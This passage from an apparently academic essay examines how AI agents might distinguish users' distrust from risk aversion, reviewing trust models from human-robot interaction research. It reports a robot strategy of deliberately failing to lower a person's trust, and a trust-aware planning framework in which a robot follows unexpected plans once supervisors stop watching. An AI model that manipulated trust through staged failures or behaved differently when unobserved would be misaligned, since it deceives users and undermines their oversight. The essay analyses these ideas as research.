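
The method, which Baillon and others developed for individual choices and Li and colleagues extended to games, then takes three steps.

1. Ambiguity aversion, b, is 1 minus the average for single outcomes and minus the average for pairs. Here it is 1 − 0.358 − 0.642 = 0.
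2. Insensitivity, a, is 1 minus three times the gap between those averages. Without insensitivity, the gap would be one third whatever Leo believed. Here it is 0.283, so a = 0.15. (This a is not the exponent in power utility.)
3. The belief in a sale is 1/2 + (0.84 − 0.16) / (2 × (1 − 0.15)) = 0.9.

Li and colleagues used this method with 182 students in Rotterdam who also played a trust game. Students with more optimistic beliefs about their partners trusted more often, and those with more ambiguity aversion trusted less often. Insensitive students acted less on their beliefs, so the optimists among them trusted less often than other optimists, and the pessimists trusted more often than other pessimists. In another working paper, Fairley found that tolerance of ambiguity helps explain trusting behaviour even after allowing for people's attitude to the risk of relying on others.

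In the 2020 experiment, Li and colleagues divided 248 students into three groups to compare three kinds of unknown odds. The first group bet on which of three letters was on a hidden card, the second on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and the third on which of three options a partner would choose in a trust game.

| What students bet on | Average ambiguity aversion (b) | Average insensitivity (a) |
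|---|---|---|
| Letter on a hidden card | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Partner's snack | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Partner's choice in a trust game | −0.05 | 0.28 |

Only the hidden card produced significant ambiguity aversion. Insensitivity was significant in all three groups and highest for the trust game. Li and colleagues conclude there was no betrayal aversion, since students disliked betting on a partner who might betray them no more than betting on one who was choosing a snack.

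That conclusion is too strong. The partner's selfish choice won the student the 15-euro prize in three of the six bets, and it never took away money she had entrusted to him. Someone who hates being let down could make these bets calmly, just as Leo could bet on the sale of a stranger's ticket. The experiment is good evidence that people don't especially dislike *unknown odds* that come from other people, but weaker evidence about how they feel when they are the ones betrayed.

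It therefore can't show what share of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's gap came from ambiguity, but it offers a simpler explanation for Leo. With the average a and b of the third group, a belief of 0.9 becomes a matching probability of about 0.81. An otherwise risk-neutral person would value the agent's plan at 81 dollars and take the dealer's 85, even if she minded neither ambiguity nor betrayal.

### Machines as trustees

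For betrayal aversion, whether users feel betrayed by an AI matters more than whether it can betray them. Vanneste and Puranam argue that this feeling depends on how much agency people attribute to the AI, meaning how far they think it plans and chooses for itself. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, which summarises their paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, people judge whether the designer is trustworthy when an AI seems to have little agency, and judge the AI itself when it seems to have a lot. The more agency it seems to have, the worse they also expect to feel if it acts against their interests.

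Giving an agent a name and a voice could therefore raise or lower the value of its plan to a user. Suppose these features raise a risk-neutral user's belief that the plan will succeed from 0.85 to 0.90, but also make a failure feel like a betrayal, which is as bad for her as losing 60 dollars. The plan's value to her falls from 85 dollars to 90 − (0.10 × 60) = 84 dollars. This argument is theoretical, and the size of either effect is an empirical question.

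The kind of failure probably matters too. A user may feel betrayed if the agent sells another client's ticket first, but not if no buyer turns up. If only one failure in five involves betrayal, Leo has a 0.02 chance of being betrayed, and he would refuse the plan only if the feeling were at least as bad as losing 250 dollars. Betrayal aversion should have little influence when people regard an agent as loyal but fallible.

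Experiments with human and computer trustees do not settle the matter. Li and colleagues read the investment games of Houser and colleagues as showing no difference between the two, while Chetty found that having a human trustee significantly changed what her students in Cape Town did. But Houser and colleagues' computer worked like the bag of balls, so their games compared trusting a person with betting on chance rather than with trusting an AI agent.

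*A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, by Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, describes an experiment by Alarcon and others in which people played a modified trust game with either a human or a small humanoid robot called NAO. Participants were less forgiving of performance errors by the robot than by the human. They also judged the robot more negatively after failures of benevolence or integrity. This suggests that people can hold disloyalty against a machine, although judging it more harshly afterwards need not mean setting a higher threshold for trusting it beforehand. The drone study by Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between trust ratings and decisions to delegate.

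Ambiguity attitudes should apply to machines as much as to anything else with unknown odds. Li and colleagues suggest that the students they studied were not averse to betting on fellow students because they felt able to judge them. Someone who has no idea how an AI agent works may feel as ignorant about it as about the hidden card. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people also tend to attribute more agency to an AI when they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. If so, an opaque agent would provoke both betrayal aversion and ambiguity aversion, and the two would be hard to tell apart.

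Alzahrani and colleagues' model of trust includes a term called "ambiguity aversion", but it measures something different, the average gap between the number of times a person overrode a robot's advice and the number of times the robot was wrong. In their study, 45 people played a card game in four sessions with the NAO robot, which advised them whether to believe an opponent's claims. After each session, the model moves its trust score a quarter of the way towards a measure of the person's latest experience. This measure falls as the "ambiguity aversion" term rises.

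Someone who follows ten pieces of advice, two of them wrong, scores 0.2 on this term, although she never avoided unknown odds. Overriding good advice also raises her score, whether she does it because she dislikes ambiguity or because she doubts the robot. People's own trust ratings did predict the model's scores, which supports the model as a whole. But an agent that used this term to measure ambiguity aversion would also be measuring distrust and ordinary mistakes.

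### Fear of blame

Leo may also refuse because someone else could blame him if the plan fails. Suppose he is selling the ticket for his sister. If the agent fails, she may ask why he let a program gamble with her money, while nobody is likely to complain about a safe 85 dollars. If he expects her anger to feel as bad as losing 60 dollars, he values the plan at 84 dollars, the same as if he feared betrayal.

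Fear of blame depends on who will learn of the decision, so it should disappear if Leo sells his own ticket in private or if his sister approves the plan herself. Betrayal aversion should remain when he sells in private. Fear of blame can also lead someone to accept a plan she dislikes. An employee may do this if her company expects everyone to use the agent, because a refusal would be harder to defend.

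Leo's choice about the bag also depends on what people would blame him for. If his sister would be just as angry about a losing draw from the bag, he will refuse the bag too and appear risk-averse. If she would object only to his relying on an AI, he will accept the bag and appear to distrust the agent.

### What an agent would estimate

An agent that recognised only distrust and risk aversion would have to attribute Leo's refusal to one of them. Suppose his fear of betrayal makes the plan worth 84 dollars to him. If the agent inferred his risk attitude from the bag of balls, it would conclude that he is risk-neutral and believes the chance is 0.84. If it accepted his statement that the chance is 0.9, it would have to explain the 84 dollars by power utility with an exponent of about 0.60. It would then predict that he values an even chance of 100 dollars at 32 dollars, when he actually values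 it at 50.

The next table shows the belief that the matching probability method would give if the agent ignored each motive. The second row covers betrayal aversion and blame that applies only to the agent's plan. The third uses the average attitudes of Li and colleagues' trust game group, and the last represents reluctance to show distrust.

| What the person feels | True belief 0.50 | True belief 0.70 | True belief 0.90 |
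|---|---|---|---|
| None of these motives | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Failure feels like losing an extra 60 dollars | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Average ambiguity attitudes | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Refusing the agent feels like losing 5 dollars | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Betrayal and blame distort the estimate most when the person thinks failure is likely. If she believes the plan has a 0.99 chance of success, they would make the estimate too low by less than 0.01. Average ambiguity attitudes would make it too low by about 0.11, because insensitivity to the odds has its largest effect near certainty. Someone who hesitates over a plan she says is almost sure to succeed is therefore more likely to be insensitive to the odds than afraid of betrayal.

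## Models that give trust and risk attitude separate terms

An agent that keeps working for the same person can build up estimates of her trust in it and of her preferences, including her attitude to risk. The trust estimate should change whenever she watches the agent succeed or fail, while the preference estimate should change little as long as the decisions and the stakes stay similar. Several research groups have built models with a term for each, but in most of them the second term represents something other than risk attitude.

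### What a refusal says about the type of person

Suppose the agent thinks a new user is equally likely to be distrustful, like Ana, or risk-averse, like Ben. Both types refuse its risky plan 90 percent of the time. When the user refuses, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is risk-averse:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The refusal leaves the odds even, and so would ten more refusals of the same plan. The agent then offers her a gamble with known odds, such as a draw from the bag of balls. Distrustful people refuse it 10 percent of the time and risk-averse people 90 percent. If she refuses again, the probability that she is risk-averse becomes

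0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If she accepts the gamble, she is distrustful with a probability of 0.9.

Real gambles probably separate distrustful people from risk-averse people less sharply, because choices between lotteries are noisy measures of risk attitude. If distrustful people refused the gamble 40 percent of the time and risk-averse people 60 percent, her refusal would raise the probability that she is risk-averse to only 0.6. Three refusals of separate gambles would raise it to only about 0.77.

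The example also leaves out people who are both distrustful and risk-averse. Suppose they are as common as each other type and refuse both offers 90 percent of the time. A user who refuses both offers then has a 0.47 chance of being only risk-averse, a 0.47 chance of being both and a 0.05 chance of being only distrustful. Her refusal of the bag is good evidence that she dislikes risk but no evidence that she trusts the agent.

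Researchers can make the same mistake when they label people by their behavior. In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) called supervisors risk-averse if they did whatever it took to make sure a robot did the right thing, but supervisors who distrusted the robot would have done the same.

### How many successes it takes

Models of trust that changes with evidence often use the Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown chance of success with two counts, one for successes and one for failures. Ana's 0.5, when it carried the weight of ten earlier sales, was a Beta(5, 5) belief, with five of each. After n more successes in a row, its mean rises to (5 + n) / (10 + n).

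A person who starts with a Beta(5, 5) prior accepts the plan to sell the concert ticket once her belief exceeds her acceptance threshold, 0.6^a. The last column gives the probability that an agent with a true chance of 0.9 would produce such a run.

| a | Acceptance threshold | Successes in a row before she accepts | Chance of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 3 | 73 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 13 | 25 percent |
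| 0.1 | 0.950 | 91 | about 1 in 15,000 |

A few failures would only delay acceptance by the person with a = 0.5, since her belief will eventually settle near 0.9. For the person with a = 0.1, each failure cancels out about 19 successes. An agent with a true 0.9 chance of success averages only nine successes per failure, so the longer she watches, the less likely she is to accept.

The time a user takes to accept therefore indicates her risk attitude only if the agent knows how fast she learns. A risk-neutral user whose starting estimate of 0.5 has the weight of 100 earlier sales needs 26 successes in a row before she accepts, and so does a user with a = 0.3 whose starting estimate of 0.5 has the weight of ten. An agent that assumed everyone starts from Beta(5, 5) would mistake the first user's slow learning for risk aversion.

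People differ in how they learn. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone advised whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which protected the soldier but took about ten seconds to deploy. Participants rated their trust in the drone after every house, and the researchers fitted a Beta model with four numbers per person: the two starting counts, how much each success added and how much each failure added.

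The model's predictions of the trust ratings were off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants fell into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and well predicted by the model; "oscillators", whose ratings changed too abruptly for the model to follow; and "disbelievers", whose trust was predictably low throughout. Disbelievers also expected less of automation in general. An agent that saw only a disbeliever's choices might conclude after fifty good recommendations that she was extremely risk-averse, even though her ratings would show that she still didn't trust the drone.

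### Trust and the cost of a broken glass

In the Beta example, the agent only waits for the user's belief to rise. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that plans around a person's trust. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case trust. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these probabilities after observing the person's actions.

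The task was to clear a table that held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself, which earned nothing. The model has three parts.

1. Trust, θ, is a score from 1 to 7. After each event it moves to a new average value, α × θ + β, plus some random variation. The numbers α and β depend on what happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass.
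2. The person's belief that the robot will manage object j is b = S(γ × θ + η), where γ and η are numbers fitted for each object. S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.
3. She lets the robot continue with probability S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

In this reference, "trust" means the belief b, which the model calculates from a more general score, θ. The last three columns of the table follow from the third formula.

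| Object | Success | Failure | Belief at which both choices are equally good | Chance of letting the robot continue at b = 0.5 | At b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Doubt about the robot hardly affects whether people intervene when it handles a bottle, but almost always leads them to intervene when it handles the glass. The formula exaggerates how erratic people are with bottles. Under it, even someone certain the robot would succeed would stop it 27 percent of the time, because the model has no parameter for how consistently people choose the better option.

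Chen and colleagues fitted the model to answers from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. The model fitted slightly better than one in which b never changed, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). This is weak support, because the trust model has at least three more adjustable numbers, and the improvement of about 3 is less than the roughly 4 that a standard test would require for significance.

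The experiments that followed are more convincing. One robot used the trust model, so it started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The other planned without it and reached for the glass first, because the glass was worth the most. Both robots always succeeded. In an online study with 201 people, partners of the trust-based robot intervened 31 percent less often on the glass and 54 percent less often on the can than partners of the other robot. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71 and 100 percent. Chen and colleagues report significantly higher total rewards for the trust-based robot in both studies. Differences in risk attitude should largely average out between online groups of about 100, so the results suggest that people rely on a robot more after they have seen it succeed at something safe.

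The model cannot separate distrust from caution as a particular person's reason for intervening, because it sets the value of a broken glass at −9 for everyone and treats points as utilities. A person might correctly give the robot a 0.9 chance of success with the glass but mind a breakage twice as much, at −18. Letting the robot continue is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 18 = 0.9 to her. With −9 in the formula, a belief of 0.825 gives the same value, so the robot would underestimate her trust.

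The same problem affects a strategy in which the robot fails deliberately. Chen and colleagues calculated what the robot should do if it had a 0.9 chance of breaking the glass and could also drop things on purpose. It reaches for the can first to see whether the person intervenes. If she doesn't, it infers that she trusts it too much and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that she will stop it when it reaches for the glass. In simulation, this strategy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. But someone who doesn't care much about spilled fish might let the robot take the can even though she doubts it will succeed. If a spill is worth −1 to her and she gives the robot a 0.5 chance of success, she lets it continue 62 percent of the time, compared with the model's prediction of 27 percent.

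The researchers note that their robot arm could not talk, so it had to communicate by failing. An agent that can talk could warn her about the glass. They also suggest learning the rewards from people instead of setting them by hand, which would at least let the model include individual preferences.

### Learning what the person values

Bhat and colleagues (2022) used fixed weights for the soldier's health and for time. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) added a system that learned each person's weights while tracking her trust. The person gives health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. In the paper's simulations, meeting a threat without the vehicle reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is d, her expected weighted loss is 10wd without the vehicle and 10(1 − w) with it.

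Trust, t, again follows a Beta distribution. The chance that she follows a recommendation is

t + (1 − t) × q

where q is the chance that she would have chosen the same action by her own preferences. In other words, with probability t she simply does what the drone recommends, and otherwise she decides for herself.

The drone starts with a probability for each possible value of w and revises it after every choice. If she follows the advice, the drone multiplies the probability of each w by t + (1 − t) × q. If she rejects the advice, the drone multiplies it by (1 − t) × (1 − q). It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

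Suppose the drone considers only two values of w, 0.5 and 0.8, and assigns them equal probability. The chance of a threat is 0.7, and the drone recommends going in without the vehicle. With the simulation's settings, q is 0.82 for someone with w = 0.5 and 0.03 for someone with w = 0.8.

- If she rejects the advice, the probability of w = 0.8 rises to 0.84, whatever her trust is. The factor 1 − t is the same for both values of w, so it cancels out.
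- If she follows the advice and t = 0.2, the probability of w = 0.8 falls to 0.21.
- If she follows the advice and t = 0.9, it falls only to 0.48, because someone so trusting would probably have followed any advice.

This is a sensible way to interpret agreement, since a very trusting user reveals little about what she wants when she says yes. The treatment of refusals is more questionable, because every refusal counts as evidence about preferences and none as evidence that the user thinks the drone has misjudged the threat. The model estimates trust from the user's ratings and from how the advice turns out, not from her choices. Under the model, a trusting user would also rarely refuse anything. With t = 0.9, Ben would accept the risky plan at least nine times in ten, although he dislikes it.

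### A preference weight is not a risk attitude

Bhat and colleagues call people with a high w risk-averse. These people do take fewer risks with the soldier, but in the model this is because they value health more than time. Given their weights on health and time, they consider only expected losses, so they are risk-neutral.

The difference matters when the stakes change. Suppose someone has w = 0.6, so that harm to the soldier is a loss of 6 and the delay a loss of 4. If she were risk-neutral, she would use the vehicle when the chance of a threat, d, was above 4/6, or 0.67. If she is risk-averse and a loss feels as bad as its square, she uses it when 36 × d is above 16, which means when d is above 0.44. A model with only weights would fit this with w = 0.69 and predict her choices perfectly at these stakes. But if a threat did twice as much harm, she would use the vehicle whenever d was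 above 0.11, while the model would predict a threshold of 0.22.

The preference weight still affects trust. The model counts a recommendation as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's weights, so a drone that gives health less weight than she does will often seem to fail. In the simulations, such mismatches reduced trust much more when threats were common. Trust could also be low when the person and the drone both gave almost all the weight to health, because the drone planned for the average outcome while the simulated person judged what actually happened. For example, if only 30 percent of sites hold a threat, a drone that always recommends the vehicle seems to have wasted time at the other 70 percent.

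Bhat and colleagues tested the system with 24 students, who each completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different version of the drone for each mission. One version did not learn the student's weights, another learned them but still based its advice on its own weights, and the adaptive version learned the student's weights and adopted them.

| Measure | Did not learn | Learned but did not adapt | Adapted |
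|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The students reported significantly more trust in the adaptive drone than in the other two and agreed with it significantly more often, but the differences in performance were not significant. They seem to have made much the same choices in all three missions, since they could see the threat level and decide for themselves. So they probably agreed with the adaptive drone more often because it recommended what they were going to do anyway. The study is good evidence that people report more trust in advice that fits their priorities, but not that they thought the drone had become better at detecting threats.

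### Drivers who see a signal

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, give trust another meaning. In their model, a self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction at the same time. The car will either go or stop, and it can nudge forward to suggest that it will go. The driver can drive on regardless or wait until the way is clear.

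Trust, θ, now runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much weight she gives to the signal:

belief that the car will go = (1 − θ) × belief before the signal + θ × belief after fully trusting the signal

Her preferences are specified separately from her belief about what the car will do. Driving on is worth 1 if the car stops and −r if it goes, where r is the penalty for a collision. Waiting is worth −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. She waits when her belief that the car will go is at least 2 / (2 + r).

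In the simulation, drivers start by giving the car a 0.2 chance of going, and r is 3, so they wait once they put that chance at 0.4 or higher. Even a signal that left no doubt would get only drivers with a θ of at least 0.25 to wait, since 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. If r were 6, a θ of about 0.06 would be enough, and if r were 8, drivers would wait without any signal.

A greater fear of loss therefore reduces the trust a person needs to have in the car before following its advice, because the car is recommending the cautious option. Ben's dislike of gambles had the opposite effect, increasing the trust he needed to have in the agent. A refusal can suggest risk aversion only when the refused advice is the riskier choice. Someone who ignores cautious advice is more likely to be bold, distrustful or both.

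The simulated cars announce their signalling rule beforehand, because in Bayesian persuasion the sender commits to a rule before it knows what it will have to signal. A car always nudges when it intends to go, and also nudges about 22 percent of the time when it intends to stop, which is the highest rate at which a nudge can still persuade the driver. With θ = 0.6, a nudge then raises the driver's belief to exactly 0.4.

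Peng and colleagues compared this with a car that used an incorrect θ of 1. That car nudged 1.45 units when 1.64 were needed, drivers ignored the nudge, and 20 percent of encounters ended in a collision. With the correct θ, there were no collisions, and 38 percent of drivers waited.

A mistake about preferences would have been just as dangerous. If r were 2 and the car used 3, drivers would wait only at a belief of 0.5. The car would have to nudge about 1.81 units, so its nudge of 1.64 would fail even with the right value for trust. The simulation could not reveal this because Peng and colleagues gave the car the correct r. They assumed the values for both trust and r instead of estimating them from behaviour, and they tested the system without human drivers. A value of r fitted to real drivers could also reflect how terrible they think a collision would be, how much they dislike risk, or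 both.

### A risk parameter fitted to people's choices

Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, estimated a parameter they called risk aversion. Their data came from 93 pairs who played the trust game for ten rounds, in which the investor received 20 new units each round. All the investors were healthy volunteers, while 55 of the trustees had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder.

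In the model, the investor starts out unsure how much guilt the trustee would feel about taking more than a fair share. She updates her belief about this from the returns, using Bayes' rule, and this changing belief is her trust. Her own guilt and how far she plans ahead stay fixed.

An earlier version overestimated by about 40 percent how much investors sent to the trustees with the disorder. Some investors held back part of their money however the trustee behaved. The researchers therefore added a number ω that multiplies what the investor keeps:

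value of a round = ω × (20 − amount sent) + amount returned

An investor with ω above 1 values the money she keeps more than the money that comes back. Like the parameter a in power utility, ω stays constant while her belief about the trustee changes.

The new term improved the predictions considerably. The average negative log-likelihood of an investor's ten choices fell from 12.94 to 9.68, which means the probability the model gave a typical choice rose from about 27 percent to about 38 percent. Guessing among the five amounts the model allowed would give 20 percent. The improvement remained after correcting for the extra parameters.

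Of these models, only this one fits a fixed reluctance, alongside a changing belief, to real choices. But ω is not quite the same as risk aversion, because it measures an attachment to the money in hand, which may come from a dislike of risk but would still affect an investor's choice if there were no risk. If an investor is certain that the trustee will return half of the tripled amount, she will get back 1.5 units for every unit she sends. A risk-averse person would take that sure profit, but if the investor's ω is 1.8 and she feels no guilt, a single round is worth most to her if she keeps everything.

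In a single round, ω is also hard to distinguish from distrust. An investor with ω = 1.4 who expects 1.4 units back for each unit sent is indifferent between sending and keeping, and so is one with ω = 1 who expects 1. Ten rounds can separate ω from distrust because good returns should change what an investor expects but not her ω.

Even so, the full model has seven parameters to explain ten choices, since it also includes one for how easily a player becomes irritated and one for how irritable she thinks her partner is. To check whether they could estimate so many, Hula and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and fitted the model to the simulated choices. They could broadly recover the parameters, though some much better than others. When ω was 1.6 or higher, investments stayed low throughout, and ω was almost the only parameter they could infer with confidence. An investor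 who never sends anything gives no sign of what she thinks of the trustee. She also gets no evidence that could change her mind, because the trustee has nothing to return.

Cooperation also depends on the trustee's guess about the investor's ω. In the simulations, trustees who thought ω was above 1.4 returned little, because they did not expect enough investment to make cooperation worthwhile. But a trustee who assumed ω was 1 could win over investors whose ω was 1.2 by making cooperative returns early in the game. Similarly, an AI agent that decides after a few refusals that a user is risk-averse may stop showing her what it can do. If she was refusing because she distrusted the agent, she would then go on refusing, which would seem to confirm the agent's guess.

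### Why risk cannot be a fixed penalty

Separate terms for trust and risk attitude are useful only if the formula combines them correctly. In Lalmohammed (2025), *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, the utility that a person gets from an AI agent is

U = T × S − λ × R − C

T is her trust, S is the reliability of the agent's output, λ is her aversion to risk, R is the perceived risk and C is the cost in time and mental effort. Each person has her own T and λ, so the formula distinguishes Ana from Ben. But R is the same for everyone, and in the formula it does not fall when trust rises.

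That can't be right for someone deciding about a risky plan. If she is sure the plan will succeed, she faces no risk, so her risk aversion should not affect her choice. The table shows this for the concert ticket and a person with a = 0.5. In the last column, I subtract a fixed penalty of 25 dollars, which gives the correct value when her belief is 0.5.

| Believed chance of success | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Value with a fixed penalty |
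|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 65 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

With the fixed penalty, she would take 80 dollars from the dealer over a guaranteed 100 from the agent. The formula also undervalues reassurance for cautious people. Raising her belief from 0.9 to 1 is worth 19 dollars to her, but the formula gives 10, the same as for a risk-neutral person. A fixed penalty would suit someone who dislikes dealing with an AI at all, however well it performs.

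Lalmohammed ran a simulation of 100 people and 500 AI agents and concluded that growing trust partly offsets the effect of perceived risk. In the formula, trust offsets risk only by adding to the total, as any other benefit would. The simulated people gain trust by approving an agent's output, whereas Ana would need to see whether the ticket sold.

An agent that relied on such a formula would misjudge Ben. At a belief of 0.9, his risk premium is 55 dollars. If the agent treated this as a fixed penalty, it would calculate that a guaranteed sale at 100 dollars was worth only 45 dollars to him and expect him to take the dealer's 60 instead. It would then have no reason to offer him a guarantee, although he would accept one.

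## When an agent should explain, change the plan or ask

When a user refuses the risky plan, the agent can explain itself, switch to a plan she likes better, or ask a question to find out why she refused. Planning researchers have developed the first two responses in detail, mostly for robots whose human supervisors are mistaken about what the robots can do.

### Correcting the person's model or acting as she expects

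*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) starts with two models of one task. The first is the robot's model, which lists the actions it can take, the requirements and cost of each action, the starting situation and the goal. The second is what a person believes the robot's model to be. When the two differ, the robot's lowest-cost plan may make no sense to the person. The robot can then explain the plan or change it.

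- Explicable planning leaves her model alone. The robot picks a plan that it can carry out and that is close to the cheapest by her model, even if it isn't the cheapest by its own.
- Model reconciliation keeps the robot's cheapest plan and corrects her model until that plan is the cheapest there too. The explanation is the set of corrections.

In an example from *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), an astronaut supervises a Mars rover that has to report on metal from two places. The rover can hold several samples, but the astronaut thinks it must empty its store before it takes another. An explicable rover drops the first sample only because he expects it to. A rover that explains itself tells him that it can hold several samples, and doesn't drop the first.

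Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm combines the two remedies. It searches through corrected versions of the person's model for the plan and explanation that minimise

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

Both costs come from the robot's model, and the plan must be the best plan in the person's corrected model. The number α sets how many corrections are worth making to save one unit of cost. If telling the astronaut about the store saves one action that costs 1, the rover explains when α is above 1. If it saves four such actions, the rover explains when α is above 0.25.

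When the robot's model differs from the person's in several ways, the robot can explain some of the differences and work around the rest. A robot that has just received a software update might reveal a few of its new abilities and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming the people around it. A robot in a collapsed building, with little bandwidth for explaining, should mostly do what its supervisor expects. But explicable planning, in which the robot acts as the person expects, can lead to a bad plan when she doesn't know about something important, such as a safety constraint that makes her preferred plan a poor choice.

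Model reconciliation can fix Ana's mistaken belief of 0.5 with one correction. Ben's model of the agent has no errors to correct, yet he still refuses. The theory assumes that each plan has a guaranteed outcome and a known cost, so it can't represent a dislike of gambles. If we added Ben's dislike to his model as an extra cost of the risky plan, model reconciliation would treat it as another error, and the agent would tell Ben what he ought to want.

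Explicable planning suits Ben, because the agent sells his ticket to the dealer. The agent would sell Ana's ticket too, and she would get 60 dollars, although one true sentence could have led her to a plan worth 90.

### Building trust before using it

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues describe a framework in which a robot that will work with the same supervisor many times can act as she expects at first, then follow its own more efficient plans once she trusts it enough to stop watching.

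1. The supervisor's trust is at one of a few levels. At each level, she watches the robot with some probability, which falls as trust rises.
2. For each task, the robot chooses among three plans. The explicable plan is one she expects or one that the robot has fully explained. The balanced plan is cheaper but only partly explained. The optimal plan is the robot's cheapest, with no explanation.
3. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. After any other plan, trust also rises if she wasn't watching, because she sees only that the robot reached its goal. If she was watching, trust stays the same or falls, and it is more likely to fall the stranger the plan looks to her.
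4. The cost of a plan is an average over whether she watches. If she watches a plan she doesn't expect, she will probably stop it, so the robot wastes the work it has done and pays a penalty for missing the goal.

The robot then chooses a plan for each trust level to keep its total cost low over many tasks, with later costs counting for less. From participants' behaviour in their experiment, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues estimated that people watch with probability 0.72 at the lowest of four trust levels, and with probabilities 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 at the next three. If the robot follows a plan that will certainly look wrong to anyone who sees it, trust at the second level rises with probability 0.36 and falls with probability 0.64, while trust at the top level stays the same with probability 0.77.

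With most settings, the best policy was to use explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and optimal plans at the two higher ones. In a simulation with the Mars rover, the best policy was to use explicable plans at all but the highest level. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for always using explicable plans.

The researchers then recruited 79 students, mostly in computer science and engineering, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a student either watched the robot, with the option of stopping it, or earned extra points by labelling images. One group's robot followed the trust-aware policy. The other groups' robots always used explicable plans, always used optimal plans, or chose between the two at random. No robot used balanced plans, so the experiment tested only two of the three choices.

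In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, significantly higher than the 0.55 with the random one and the 0.39 with the one that always used its optimal plan. Trust grew fastest with the robot that was always explicable, though not significantly faster than with the trust-aware one. The total cost, which included the time students spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always explicable one.

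That twentyfold saving depends heavily on the map used in the fourth task. Students saw a different task at each trust level. In the first three tasks, the explicable plan cost between 2 and 9 units more than the optimal one, but in the fourth it cost 500 units instead of 19. Students incurred this much higher cost whenever they trusted the always explicable robot enough to reach the fourth task. The experiment is good evidence that acting as people expect builds trust, but the size of the saving reflects how the researchers designed the tasks.

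They also left out students who watched in three rounds or fewer, which removed about a third of the trust-aware and always explicable groups. How often people watch depends partly on how the robot behaves, so excluding these students could have distorted the comparison.

The framework tracks only the person's trust, but the students' decision to watch was itself a gamble. A student who labelled images earned 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. One who watched earned 100 if it succeeded and 50 if she stopped it in time. A risk-neutral student should therefore stop watching when she thinks the robot has more than a 0.6 chance of success, the same threshold as Ana's for the ticket. A risk-averse student would keep watching even when she thought the chance was higher, so the estimated probabilities reflect risk attitude as well as trust.

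With someone like Ben, the policy goes wrong however the agent measures trust. If it asks him, he rates it highly because he knows its record. The agent then places him at the top level and chooses the risky plan. Ben stops the plan if he is watching, but otherwise the agent takes a risk with his money that he would have refused. If the agent instead infers trust from his refusals, it places him at the bottom level and makes a few safe sales to gain his trust. Under its rules, three explicable plans move a person from the lowest level to the highest, so it then proposes the risky plan again, and Ben refuses for the same reason as before.

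Zahedi, Verma and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, so that nothing terrible happens when nobody is watching. They suggest that a robot unsure of its model should assign a very large penalty to unwatched failures, which would stop it from seeking complete trust. For Ben, though, the unwatched plan can be wrong even if the agent's model of the task is correct.

### The value of asking first

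An agent has to decide what to do before it knows whether a person refused because of distrust or aversion to risk. Let w be the probability that the person is like Ana, and 1 − w the probability that the person is like Ben. Explaining the agent's record costs 5 dollars' worth of time and effort and convinces only someone like Ana. Asking about a gamble with known odds costs 1 dollar and reveals the person's type without error. The agent gives the safe plan to anyone who remains unconvinced.

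The values below are in dollars. The risky plan is worth 90 to Ana once she believes the agent's true chance of success.

| What the agent does | Value if she is like Ana | Value if she is like Ben | Average |
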